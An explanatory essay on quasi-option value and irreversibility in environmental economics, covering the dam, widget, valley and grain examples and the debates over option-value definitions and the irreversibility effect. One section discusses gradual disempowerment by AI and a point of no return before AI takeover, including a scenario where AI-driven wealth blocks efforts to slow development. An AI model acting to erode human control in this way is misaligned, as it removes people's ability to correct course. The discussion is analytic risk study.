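# Quasi-option value and the case for acting before the capacity to act declines

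## Why does it matter whether an action or a loss can be undone?

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the value of being able to use information that arrives later, given that nobody has taken an irreversible step in the meantime. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, where some mistakes are practically permanent, and later applied it to pollution and climate change. The same reasoning bears on a newer worry about artificial intelligence (AI), that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture and be unable to regain it.

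### Flooding a valley now or deciding in ten years

Suppose a government is considering a hydroelectric dam that would flood a valley. It knows fairly well what the electricity is worth, but much less about the value of the valley, which depends on how many people will want to walk and fish there in future and on what biologists have yet to find there. The government can build the dam now, protect the valley permanently, or wait ten years to decide.

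Cost-benefit analysts usually handle this kind of uncertainty with expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars at today's value. Net of construction costs, the dam would bring in 10 over the first ten years and 60 after that. The intact valley would bring in almost nothing over the first ten years. After the first ten years it would be worth either 100 or 10, with equal odds, and the government would know which by then.

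| Choice | If the valley proves to be worth 100 | If the valley proves to be worth 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dam now | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Protect the valley for good | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Wait ten years, then choose | 100 | 60 | 80 |

Waiting is worth 80, more than building the dam now (70) or protecting the valley permanently (55). An official who compares only the dam with permanent protection will build. Waiting means giving up ten years of electricity, but it lets the government keep the valley if it turns out to be worth keeping and build the dam otherwise.

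This result does not depend on fear of risk. Every figure in the last column is a plain average, so a government that cared only about averages would still wait. The official's mistake is to treat a decision that the government could make later, with better knowledge, as one it has to make today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that replacing uncertain future benefits with their average may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have done it anyway.

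The result depends on the government learning something and on the dam being permanent. If ten years brought no news about the valley, the government would face the same averages, build the dam late, and end up with 60. If engineers could remove the dam at no cost and the valley would recover completely, the government should build at once, collect the first 10, and then keep or remove the dam according to what it had learned, for an expected value of 90. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn by waiting as the features that have to occur together. Even when they do, building now can be better than waiting, as it would be if the first decade of electricity were worth 25 instead of 10, which would raise the value of building now to 85.

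Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, studied a proposal to build a hydroelectric dam in Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They expected the dam's advantage to shrink as newer plants made other electricity cheaper, and they expected demand for wilderness recreation to grow. They showed that it can be right not to build even when today's benefits exceed today's costs, if society would soon want to reverse the development and could not. But their model treats these trends as foreseeable, so it gives no reason to delay the decision. On their analysis, the dam should be built immediately or not at all. Delaying the decision makes sense only when there is something to learn in the meantime, a possibility that Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced in 1974.

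### Sunk costs and the option to wait

Companies face a similar problem when they invest. Much of what they spend is a sunk cost, which they cannot recover if they later reverse the decision. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. The owner could sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant is worth little to the buyer too.

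Pindyck illustrates the consequences with an imaginary widget factory. It costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, which leaves a gain of $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should go ahead whenever that figure is positive. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price rises, has an expected gain of $386 in today's money, so the freedom to decide later is worth $86.

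Economists call this freedom a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse step later instead of now. Investing uses up the option, so the option's value is one of the costs of investing. In the widget case, building today costs $800 for the factory plus $386 for the lost option, and the total of $1,186 is more than the factory is worth. Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that the value of waiting can be significant under realistic assumptions. As with the dam, the conclusion can be reversed. If the factory cost less than $642, Pindyck's firm should build it at once, because waiting would lose more from a year of missed sales than the firm could gain from what it learned.

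### What makes something irreversible

"Irreversible" is harder to define than these examples suggest. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. A definition that broad cannot help anyone choose between building a dam and preserving a valley. The OECD chapter treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A forest cleared for farming may grow back and look much like the old one, but its ecology will differ.

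Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, offer a more practical test: a decision is irreversible if, as things look today, reversing it could never be worthwhile, whatever people learn later. Their example is a steel mill on the edge of a lake. Its owners could physically convert it into a non-polluting bowling alley, but if nobody expects that this could ever be worthwhile, the decision to allow the mill is economically irreversible. The decision can also count as reversible even if the local trout die out permanently, as long as the trout matter little compared with the decision-maker's other aims.

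Fisher and Hanemann also consider irreversible harm caused by inaction, which they call a "sin of omission". Sewage carries nutrients into a lake, where they feed algae. After the sewage stops, the lake may take years to recover, and the trout may never return because another species has taken their place. If a government builds a treatment plant and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the discharges resume, but if it waits and later learns that the lake was close to collapse, it may have no remedy. Delaying a dam preserves the valley and the chance to build later, but delaying pollution control can mean losing the lake, so waiting does not always keep a choice open.

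### Gradual disempowerment and the capacity to act

The possible loss of human influence to AI is closer to the lake than to the dam, since it could happen without anyone deciding on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. They do so partly because people act deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thinking. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, that dependence may end, and the systems may drift away from what people want even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture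 gradual disempowerment, and argue that it could become "effectively irreversible".

A society could in principle take its influence back, but it would need the capacity to act, which here means the ability to notice a threat, agree on a response and carry it out. It could fail at any of these steps, for example by seeing the problem but being unable to agree on what to do, or by passing a law that it can no longer enforce. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they warn that the process could undermine the usual ways of correcting course. They also believe it is still possible to intervene. Their case rests on an analysis of incentives, and they list measuring human influence among the work that researchers have yet to do.

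If a society's capacity to act declines for long enough, it reaches a point of no return, after which it can no longer change the outcome much. This may come well before any visible harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that planning to reduce AI risk should focus on the day when people lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which could fall years before AI systems hold any obvious political power. In one scenario, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow things down. There has been no dramatic loss of control, but it is too late for a political movement to succeed. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may already have begun. In that case, "point of no return" would be shorthand for a period rather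 than a single day.

### The puzzle

The risk of an irreversible loss does not by itself justify acting early, because early action can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy that "work in opposite directions". A policy to cut pollution imposes sunk costs. Power companies may have to install scrubbers to clean their smoke, and other firms may have to scrap working machines. If the pollution later turns out to do little harm, nobody gets that money back, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may do permanent damage during the wait, which is a reason to act. An analyst who overlooks the sunk costs will recommend the policy too readily, and overlooking the permanent damage has the opposite effect. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental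 Policy*, likewise find that irreversible damage can push policy towards more conservation and sunk costs towards less.

The same theory therefore supports warnings against both allowing an irreversible loss and rushing into an irreversible policy. These warnings can conflict, so people on both sides of a dispute can appeal to the theory in good faith. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where some argue for postponing controls because the science is advancing quickly. Postponement could avoid spending money that society could not recover if the controls proved unnecessary, but any assessment of it must also include the warming that continues in the meantime.

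AI policy has its own version of this problem, called the "evidence dilemma". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump suddenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. Acting early and waiting can therefore both have consequences that are hard to undo. The warnings do not settle how the two risks compare, and the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations.

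A declining capacity to act weakens the case for waiting, which assumes, for both the valley and the widget factory, that the decision-maker will still be free to choose when the information arrives. Suppose that in ten years the ministry responsible for the valley may have lost the power to overrule the electricity company. It could then learn that the valley is worth 100 and be unable to save it, so the 80 in the table is too high. Pindyck's 1990 paper makes the general point that the less time a firm has to delay, and the more delay costs, the less irreversibility should affect its decision. When the choice is now or never, the simple comparison of averages is correct.

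That comparison need not favour precaution. In the invented example, it favours the dam by 70 to 55. A society that expects to lose influence has less reason to count on deciding later, but the measure it adopts today may still be wrong, and the society may also be mistaken about losing influence.

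## How is quasi-option value defined and calculated?

### The papers of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974) named quasi-option value (QOV) in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity such as clearing a forest, and that the best policy then usually restricts the activity to some degree. Clearing the forest has an extra cost because people can no longer act on what they later learn about its value.

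Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by studying whether to sacrifice public forests for a ring road around Paris. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they have no aversion to risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. The term now refers to the result that, under certain conditions, the prospect of learning more justifies committing less now to anything that cannot be undone.

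Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the assumptions behind these results. A decision-maker chooses how much of a piece of wild land to develop in each of two periods, the present and the future, and development is irreversible. The decision-maker knows the benefits for the first period but not the second, and is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. Information about the second period arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this last assumption very important, and defend it by noting that people can learn whether a wild plant has medical uses by studying it, without clearing its habitat. The effect can weaken or reverse without these assumptions.

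The proof depends on whether the decision-maker chooses before or after averaging over the land's possible values. Someone who will learn the true value can pick the better use in each case, and the value of that plan is the average over the cases, while someone who will learn nothing has to pick one use for all of them. The informed person can't do worse on average, because they can always ignore what they learn. The prospect of learning therefore never lowers the value of leaving the land alone, and may raise it. It adds nothing to the value of developing today, because the developer will have no choice left when the information arrives.

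### Three values of an undeveloped valley

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, turns this reasoning into a usable formula. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a valley. The variable x₁ is 1 if it develops in the first period and 0 if it does not, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second period. Development is irreversible, so x₂ = 1 whenever x₁ = 1. The benefits are u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, both in present value. Here θ is whatever the government does not yet know, such as how much the valley is worth, and E denotes an expected value.

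Developing now is worth

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

This figure is the same whether or not the government will learn anything, because it has no decision left to make. The value of preserving the valley in the first period, however, depends on what the government will be able to do in the second. If it will have learned θ by then, and can choose again, preserving is worth

Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max{u₂(0, 0, θ), u₂(0, 1, θ)}],

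where "max" means the larger of the two figures and the superscript stands for learning. If the government can postpone the decision but will learn nothing in the meantime, preserving is worth

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max{E[u₂(0, 0, θ)], E[u₂(0, 1, θ)]}.

And if the choice is now or never, so that a valley preserved today stays preserved, the value is

Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].

Quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes, given that the government has not developed the valley:

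QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0).

The move from a now-or-never choice to one that the government can postpone, without any learning, adds what Traeger calls the simple option value:

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0).

Neither can be negative, since the government may ignore the information and need not use the option.

Cost-benefit analysts traditionally look at the project's net present value (NPV), which is V(1) − Vⁿ(0), and recommend the project if the figure is positive. A government that can wait and learn should instead compare V(1) with Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both gives the rule that it should develop now only if

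NPV > QOV + SOV.

### A worked example

Suppose development yields 18 now and 20 later. Preservation yields nothing now and, with equal chance, either 60 or 0 later. If the government waits and then develops, it gives up the 18 but still gets the 20.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now, V(1) | 18 + 20 | 38 |
| Preserve, now or never, Vⁿ(0) | average of 60 and 0 | 30 |
| Preserve, postpone without learning, Vᵖ(0) | larger of 30 and 20 | 30 |
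| Preserve, postpone and learn, Vˡ(0) | average of 60 and 20 | 40 |
| Net present value | 38 − 30 | 8 |
| Quasi-option value | 40 − 30 | 10 |
| Simple option value | 30 − 30 | 0 |

The right choice is to wait, which is worth 10 on average, while developing now is worth 8. A government following the traditional rule would develop the valley at once, because the net present value is positive. The whole QOV comes from the case in which the valley turns out to be worthless. In that case, the news leads the government to develop the valley and get 20, instead of preserving it and getting nothing. This happens half the time, so the information is worth 10. The value of waiting can therefore come from being able to develop later as well as from being able to go on preserving.

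The simple option value is zero here because a government that learned nothing would leave the valley alone in the second period anyway. For the hydroelectric dam in the previous section, by contrast, waiting without news was worth 60 and permanent protection 55, so the simple option value is 5. The QOV is 20, the difference between waiting with news (80) and waiting without it (60). Their sum, 25, is well above the dam's net present value of 15.

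Developing at once can be right even when QOV is positive. If development of the valley yielded 25 now instead of 18, its net present value would be 15 and the QOV would still be 10, so the government should develop immediately. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed that QOV was always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that the disagreement came from confusing QOV with the net benefit of preservation, Vˡ(0) − V(1), which is −5 with the higher yield. They quoted Arrow and Fisher, who had written that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

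Fisher and Hanemann describe QOV as a shadow tax, a notional charge that corrects the calculation of a decision-maker who ignores the possibility of learning. In the original example, a charge of 10 cuts the value of developing from 38 to 28, below the 30 this decision-maker expects from preservation. With the higher yield, developing is worth 35 after the charge, so it is still the better choice.

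Whether to wait also depends on how much less a benefit is worth when it comes later. In an example of Traeger's, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal odds. Waiting allows the decision-maker to avoid the failure but delays a good return. They should wait only if a benefit one period away is worth more than two-thirds of the same benefit today.

### How QOV relates to the value of information

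In decision theory, the value of information is how much more the best plan is worth when the decision-maker has the information before choosing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that QOV, though similar, is a distinct measure. QOV is a conditional value of information, because it measures what the information is worth provided that nobody has developed the land.

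In the valley example, the government's best plan without information is to develop now, which is worth 38. With information, its best plan is to wait, which is worth 40. The ordinary value of information is therefore 2. The QOV is 10 because it is the difference between 40 and the 30 that the government would get by preserving the valley without information, even though developing would be the better choice in that case. Fisher and Hanemann prove that QOV is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information.

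The difference matters if the government can get the information only by paying for a study. It should pay at most 2. If it paid 5 because the QOV is 10, it would end up with an average of 35, which is less than it would get by developing the valley immediately.

*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) recounts that Hanemann also compared the undeveloped valley with a financial option. By not developing, the government holds an option worth Vˡ(0), which is 40 in the example. The option's price is the 38 the government gives up by not developing now. Hanemann added that some of these conclusions need to be modified when the government can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none.

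### The Dixit-Pindyck option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* made the comparison with financial options familiar to a wide audience. Their measure of option value is the best a firm can do if it may invest now or later, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In Traeger's notation,

DPOV = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}.

For the valley, the first maximum is 40 and the second is 38, so the Dixit-Pindyck option value is 2. It measures how much the government gains from being able to postpone the decision, compared with making the best choice available today. The QOV of 10 measures only how much learning adds to the value of one option, preserving the valley for now.

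The gap between them depends on how attractive it is to develop immediately. The next table changes only the first-period yield of development.

| Yield of development now | NPV | QOV | Dixit-Pindyck value | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2 | 10 | 10 | Wait |
| 18 | 8 | 10 | 2 | Wait |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 | Develop now |

The Dixit-Pindyck value is easier to use as a decision rule. If it is positive, the government should wait. If it is zero, the government can use the traditional net present value test, which may favor either developing now or never developing. Traeger considers QOV, together with the simple option value, more useful for understanding the trade-off, because they show the gain from learning separately from the cost of waiting without learning.

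Quasi-option value differs from the Dixit-Pindyck option value, though economists confused the two for several years. Fisher argued in 1997 that they were formally equivalent. He reasoned, plausibly, that an option to postpone an investment is valuable only because the firm will learn something, and that the information is valuable only because the firm can still postpone. Fisher's proof wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value as one maximum minus another and cancelled the terms that appeared in both, which works only if waiting is the better choice in both. In the valley example, the first maximum comes from waiting and the second from developing now, so the terms do not cancel.

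Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaws in the proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into QOV and the pure postponement value, which is the gain or loss from delay when there is nothing to learn. For the valley, delay without learning yields 30 instead of 38, a loss of 8. Adding the QOV of 10 gives a Dixit-Pindyck value of 2.

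The value of waiting to build Pindyck's widget factory can be divided in the same way. Building it at once brings a gain of $300. Building it a year later, whatever happened to the price, would bring an expected gain of $272.73 in today's money, so pure delay costs $27.27. Learning the price before deciding adds $113.64, which is the QOV. Subtracting the cost of delay leaves $86.36, which Pindyck rounds to $86, as the value of being free to decide later. A firm that compared the $300 with the QOV alone would wrongly build immediately, because it would have left out the simple option value, the $272.73 it could expect from building next year without learning the price first.

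Aslaksen and Synnestvedt found that this correction was itself incomplete. Mensink and Requate considered only decision-makers who would invest at once if they expected to learn nothing. Others would hold off anyway, like the government in the first row of the table, and for that government the two option values are both 10. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt suggest that Fisher, who was thinking about preservation, may have taken this case for granted. They also note that the two values match only if the analyst uses the same figure for what happens when nobody invests. Traeger's formula covers all the cases:

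DPOV = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − V(1)]₋.

The term [NPV]₊ is the net present value if positive and zero otherwise. The last term equals Vˡ(0) − V(1) if negative and zero otherwise. It keeps the option value from falling below zero when developing now is best. In the table's last row, for example, the formula gives 10 + 0 − 15 + 5 = 0.

The terms are still used inconsistently. The OECD chapter on quasi-option value mentions Traeger's finding that it differs from the Dixit-Pindyck value, but defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the better of two immediate commitments, developing now or preserving forever. Whenever waiting is the best choice, this equals the Dixit-Pindyck value, which for the valley is 2 instead of 10. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check what the analyst subtracted.

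### The older "option value"

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something else. Burton Weisbrod introduced that concept in 1964 as an extra value people may place on keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it or be able to get it. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that later research showed this value arises from aversion to risk.

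Suppose someone has an even chance of wanting to visit a national park next year, and a visit would be worth $100 to them if they did. The expected benefit is $50. If they would pay up to $55 today for guaranteed access, option value in the older sense is $5. If they would pay at most $45, it is −$5. Economists now generally agree that this option value can be positive or negative, depending on people's preferences.

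QOV can't be negative, and a risk-neutral government has as much reason to consider it as a risk-averse one. It also requires that someone can revisit the decision after learning more, whereas the would-be visitor need not expect to learn anything before paying. Authors don't always use different names for the two concepts. Fisher, both alone and with Hanemann, writes "option value" when he means the 1974 concept.

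### Putting a figure on it

Fisher and Hanemann calculated QOV for a partly realistic case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico, and breeders hoped to use it to produce corn that would grow back every year without replanting. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving the area would bring any such benefit, worth at most $6.82 billion, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would bring a benefit, worth at most $7 billion. The average future benefit was $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation.

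Despite that large gap, the QOV was $328 million. Development should go ahead immediately only if its first-period benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this amount. The $2.348 billion gap between the future averages does not affect this decision, because a government that waits can still develop the area later and collect the benefits. In Traeger's terms, the gap is part of the net present value but is also the simple option value, so it appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out. The figures illustrate the method and are not an estimate for the real site. Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", since the plant had already been found when they wrote.

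They also suggest a survey that could ask planners what they would pay for information that arrives before the later decision, assuming they do not develop the land now. They concede that the question is complicated, though it would be put to professional decision-makers and not the general public.

Freeman and colleagues argue, in a textbook passage that the OECD chapter quotes, that calculating QOV requires comparing the best plan that uses later information with a plan that ignores it. An analyst who can do this already knows the best plan and so has little use for the QOV figure. QOV is the gain from making the decision properly, so it would be wrong to estimate it separately and add it to a list of a forest's benefits, next to timber and recreation.

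Few studies have measured how large that gain is for real environmental decisions. The OECD chapter describes a survey about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. It estimated that people would need compensation of more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement to commit to it now instead of waiting a year to learn more about its value to them, but the survey had only 158 respondents. The prospect of learning weakened the case for this environmental improvement because the improvement was the commitment. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest than certainty would. But the effect was considerably smaller than that of more ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world and how quickly their value will rise as they become scarcer.

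## When does the prospect of learning more justify greater precaution now?

The irreversibility effect always holds under the previous section's assumptions, which make it best to develop either everything or nothing. But many decisions are about how much to do, such as how much carbon dioxide to emit or how much of a forest to clear. Economists found that the effect can disappear or even reverse in these decisions, so that people who expect to learn more should sometimes take a larger irreversible step today.

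### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared decision-makers who face the same choice with the same initial beliefs, and who differ only in how much they will learn before they choose again. Let x₁ be the size of the irreversible step they take now, and x₂ their later choice. The unknown facts about the world are z₁, z₂ and so on, and ξ is the list of probabilities that a decision-maker assigns to them when making the later choice. If U is the total benefit, the best result the decision-maker can then expect is

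J(x₁, ξ) = max over x₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ U(x₁, x₂, zᵢ).

The first step may limit the available values of x₂. The slope ∂J/∂x₁ measures how much a slightly larger first step would raise or lower J.

Epstein proved, under some technical assumptions, that better information never increases the size of the first step if this slope is a concave function of ξ, and never decreases it if the slope is convex. If the slope is neither, the effect depends on the details of the problem and on what kind of information is coming.

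A function is concave if its value at the average of two points is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. Someone who will learn nothing keeps today's beliefs, while someone who will learn everything ends up certain, though they cannot say today of what. Better information therefore spreads later beliefs further apart without changing their average. If the slope is concave in beliefs, this spreading lowers the slope's average, which makes each extra bit of commitment look worse to someone who expects to learn.

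One of Epstein's examples is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more later but can't turn a road back into a farm. Suppose a road on one particular acre will later prove to be worth either 10 more or 10 less than a farm, with equal odds. If the planner will learn nothing, the average difference is zero, so paving the acre now has no expected later loss. If the planner will learn the answer, paving now loses nothing in the good case, because they would have paved the acre anyway, but loses 10 in the bad case. The expected later loss is therefore 5, which is a reason to pave less now. Information has this effect only if it could change what the planner does. Epstein shows that being able to distinguish two reports that would both lead to more paving makes no difference to today's choice.

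The simpler proof for the all-or-nothing case does not work when the planner can choose how much land to develop. It relies on information adding nothing to the value of development, but information does add value to partial development, because the rest of the land is still undecided. The irreversibility effect then holds only if information adds more to the value of developing a little than to the value of developing a lot. This is true of the farmland, where paving today affects the later period only by limiting what the planner can do.

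Even the all-or-nothing result depends on the step being irreversible. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, shows that if a government can restore developed land at a cost, better information may lead it to develop either more or less. In the valley example from the previous section, suppose development yields 8 now and 20 later, an intact valley will later be worth either 60 or 0, and the government can restore a developed valley completely for 10. If the government will learn nothing, preserving the valley is worth 30 and developing it is worth 28. If it will learn the valley's value, preserving is worth 40 but developing is worth 43, because the government can restore the valley if it proves valuable and keep the development if it does not. The prospect of learning therefore changes the right decision from preservation to development.

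### Why better information can justify using more today

The effect can also fail when the step is completely irreversible. Epstein showed this using the example of a person who divides their wealth between spending and saving. The example of an invented village shows the same thing with simpler numbers.

A village has 60 sacks of grain. The villagers eat some this year and plant the rest in four fields, only one of which will get enough rain. Each sack planted in that field returns four sacks next year, and seed planted elsewhere returns nothing. Without a forecast, the villagers spread the seed evenly and harvest one sack for every sack they plant. A reliable forecast would let them put all the seed in the right field and harvest four sacks for every sack planted. It would arrive after they had decided how much to eat, but before planting.

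How much they should eat depends on how quickly extra grain loses its value to them as they get more of it. Economists often describe this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more unit if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The next table assumes that the villagers care equally about both years.

| γ | Sacks eaten this year, no forecast coming | Sacks eaten this year, forecast coming | Sacks eaten next year, forecast coming |
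|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 192 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 80 |

The forecast makes seed more productive, which is a reason to plant more. It also makes the villagers better off next year however much they plant, which is a reason to eat more now. When γ is 2, the second reason is stronger, so the prospect of learning leads them to eat 40 sacks instead of 30, even though eating grain is as irreversible as paving a farm.

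### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied the same conflict for products that may turn out to be toxic. They asked whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

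In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of what they consume now remains harmful, as carbon dioxide does when it stays in the atmosphere. The total benefit is

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)),

where u and v convert consumption into wellbeing and x is the unknown damage per unit. Scientists learn more about x before people choose c₂. Gollier and colleagues found that this progress leads people to consume less today only if their prudence is greater than twice their absolute risk aversion.

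Both terms describe the function v. Its first derivative, v′(c), is the value of one more unit of consumption to someone who already has c. Absolute risk aversion, A(c) = −v″(c)/v′(c), measures how quickly that value falls as consumption rises, and so how much a person dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, P(c) = −v‴(c)/v″(c), measures how strongly a riskier future leads a person to save more. A person can dislike risk without being prudent in this sense, if uncertainty about the future makes them unhappy but does not lead them to save more.

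The condition P > 2A is easiest to check when relative risk aversion is constant, as it was for the villagers. In that case v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c if γ is 1, and the derivatives give

A(c) = γ/c and P(c) = (γ + 1)/c.

Prudence is greater than twice risk aversion when γ + 1 > 2γ, that is, when γ is below 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of learning has no effect on today's consumption, and above 1 it raises consumption. Gollier and colleagues note that statistical estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100. A value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments. If γ is that high, scientific progress is a reason to consume more of the suspect product today.

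Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, uses the example of a possibly toxic product to explain how expecting better research can both weaken and strengthen the case for precaution. Consumers can reason that it is safe to take more risk now because they will be able to stop if the product proves toxic. But their later consumption will depend on what the research finds, and not knowing the findings yet adds to the risk they face. That gives a sufficiently prudent consumer a reason to cut back now.

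Gollier and colleagues then added a limit on what people can do later by assuming that they cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their numerical example, damage is either high or low with equal odds, and they compare no research with research that shifts the odds to 70:30 one way or the other. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of this research cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. When γ is 1, learning has no effect until the limit binds, and then it reduces consumption. When γ is 2, the two influences conflict, and a little more information can raise or lower consumption, depending on how much information there already is.

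### How widely the effect holds

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the effect holds more widely than these results suggest. They object that Gollier and colleagues present their condition as both necessary and sufficient when it is only sufficient. The condition relies on Epstein's theorem, and a problem that fails Epstein's test may still show the irreversibility effect.

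This objection is correct for any single problem with a particular kind of information. But Gollier and colleagues wanted a guarantee covering every possible improvement in information, which requires the condition. By Epstein's theorem, when the slope is neither concave nor convex, some information makes the first step larger and some makes it smaller. The objection also does not help when the slope curves the wrong way throughout. In the toxic-product model without the limit, that happens whenever γ is above 1, and better information then never reduces consumption today.

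Narain and colleagues also reconsider one of Epstein's apparent exceptions. A firm has to order machines before it knows the price of its product and can't change their number later, but it hires workers after learning more about the price. Better information leads the firm to order fewer machines in some cases and more in others. Narain and colleagues propose measuring the firm's flexibility by the range of output it can later produce. Having few machines gives the firm a wider range if workers can easily replace machines, and having many does if they can't. In both cases, better information moves the firm towards the more flexible choice. On this definition, the prospect of learning more still favours keeping options open, but that doesn't always mean committing less, so a decision-maker has to work out which choice is more flexible.

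Narain and colleagues accept two real exceptions. One involves benefits that rise, fall and rise again as people use more of a resource, which they consider unusual. The other is Epstein's savings problem, which they attribute to people's reluctance to let consumption vary over time (a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution) rather than to their dislike of risk. The usual formula uses one parameter, γ, for both attitudes, so they ran simulations that separated them. Learning could reduce saving only when people were reluctant to shift consumption between periods, whether their risk aversion was high or low. The village example is consistent with this, because the villagers' harvest is certain with or without the forecast, so risk cannot explain why some of them eat more. The published version, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007), keeps the same exception.

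Narain and colleagues regard the savings problem as a special case, because analysts normally add up a project's benefits over time without considering how evenly they are spread. This reasoning works well for a single dam, which hardly changes how rich the country will be. It is weaker for threats that could change a whole society's living standards, because then it matters how well off people will be when the new information arrives.

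### Pollution and the cost of controlling it

Economists have tested these ideas mainly on climate change. Some economists had argued that the prospect of better information calls for larger cuts in emissions now. In response, Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions, so his theorem cannot settle the question.

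Warming differs from the farmland example because today's emissions do direct harm later, as well as limiting later choices. The limit, which is that people cannot take carbon dioxide back out of the air, may also matter little. Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that people would ever want to do this. They expected that a society that received bad news would have to cut its emissions sharply but would still emit something. If so, it would never reach the limit of zero emissions, and irreversibility would give no extra reason for caution.

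Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an existing empirical model of warming and found that, for most parameter values, a society that expects to learn about the damage should cut emissions by less today than one that does not. This does not imply that the cuts should be small, since a society could have good reason to cut emissions deeply even if expecting better information justified slightly smaller cuts.

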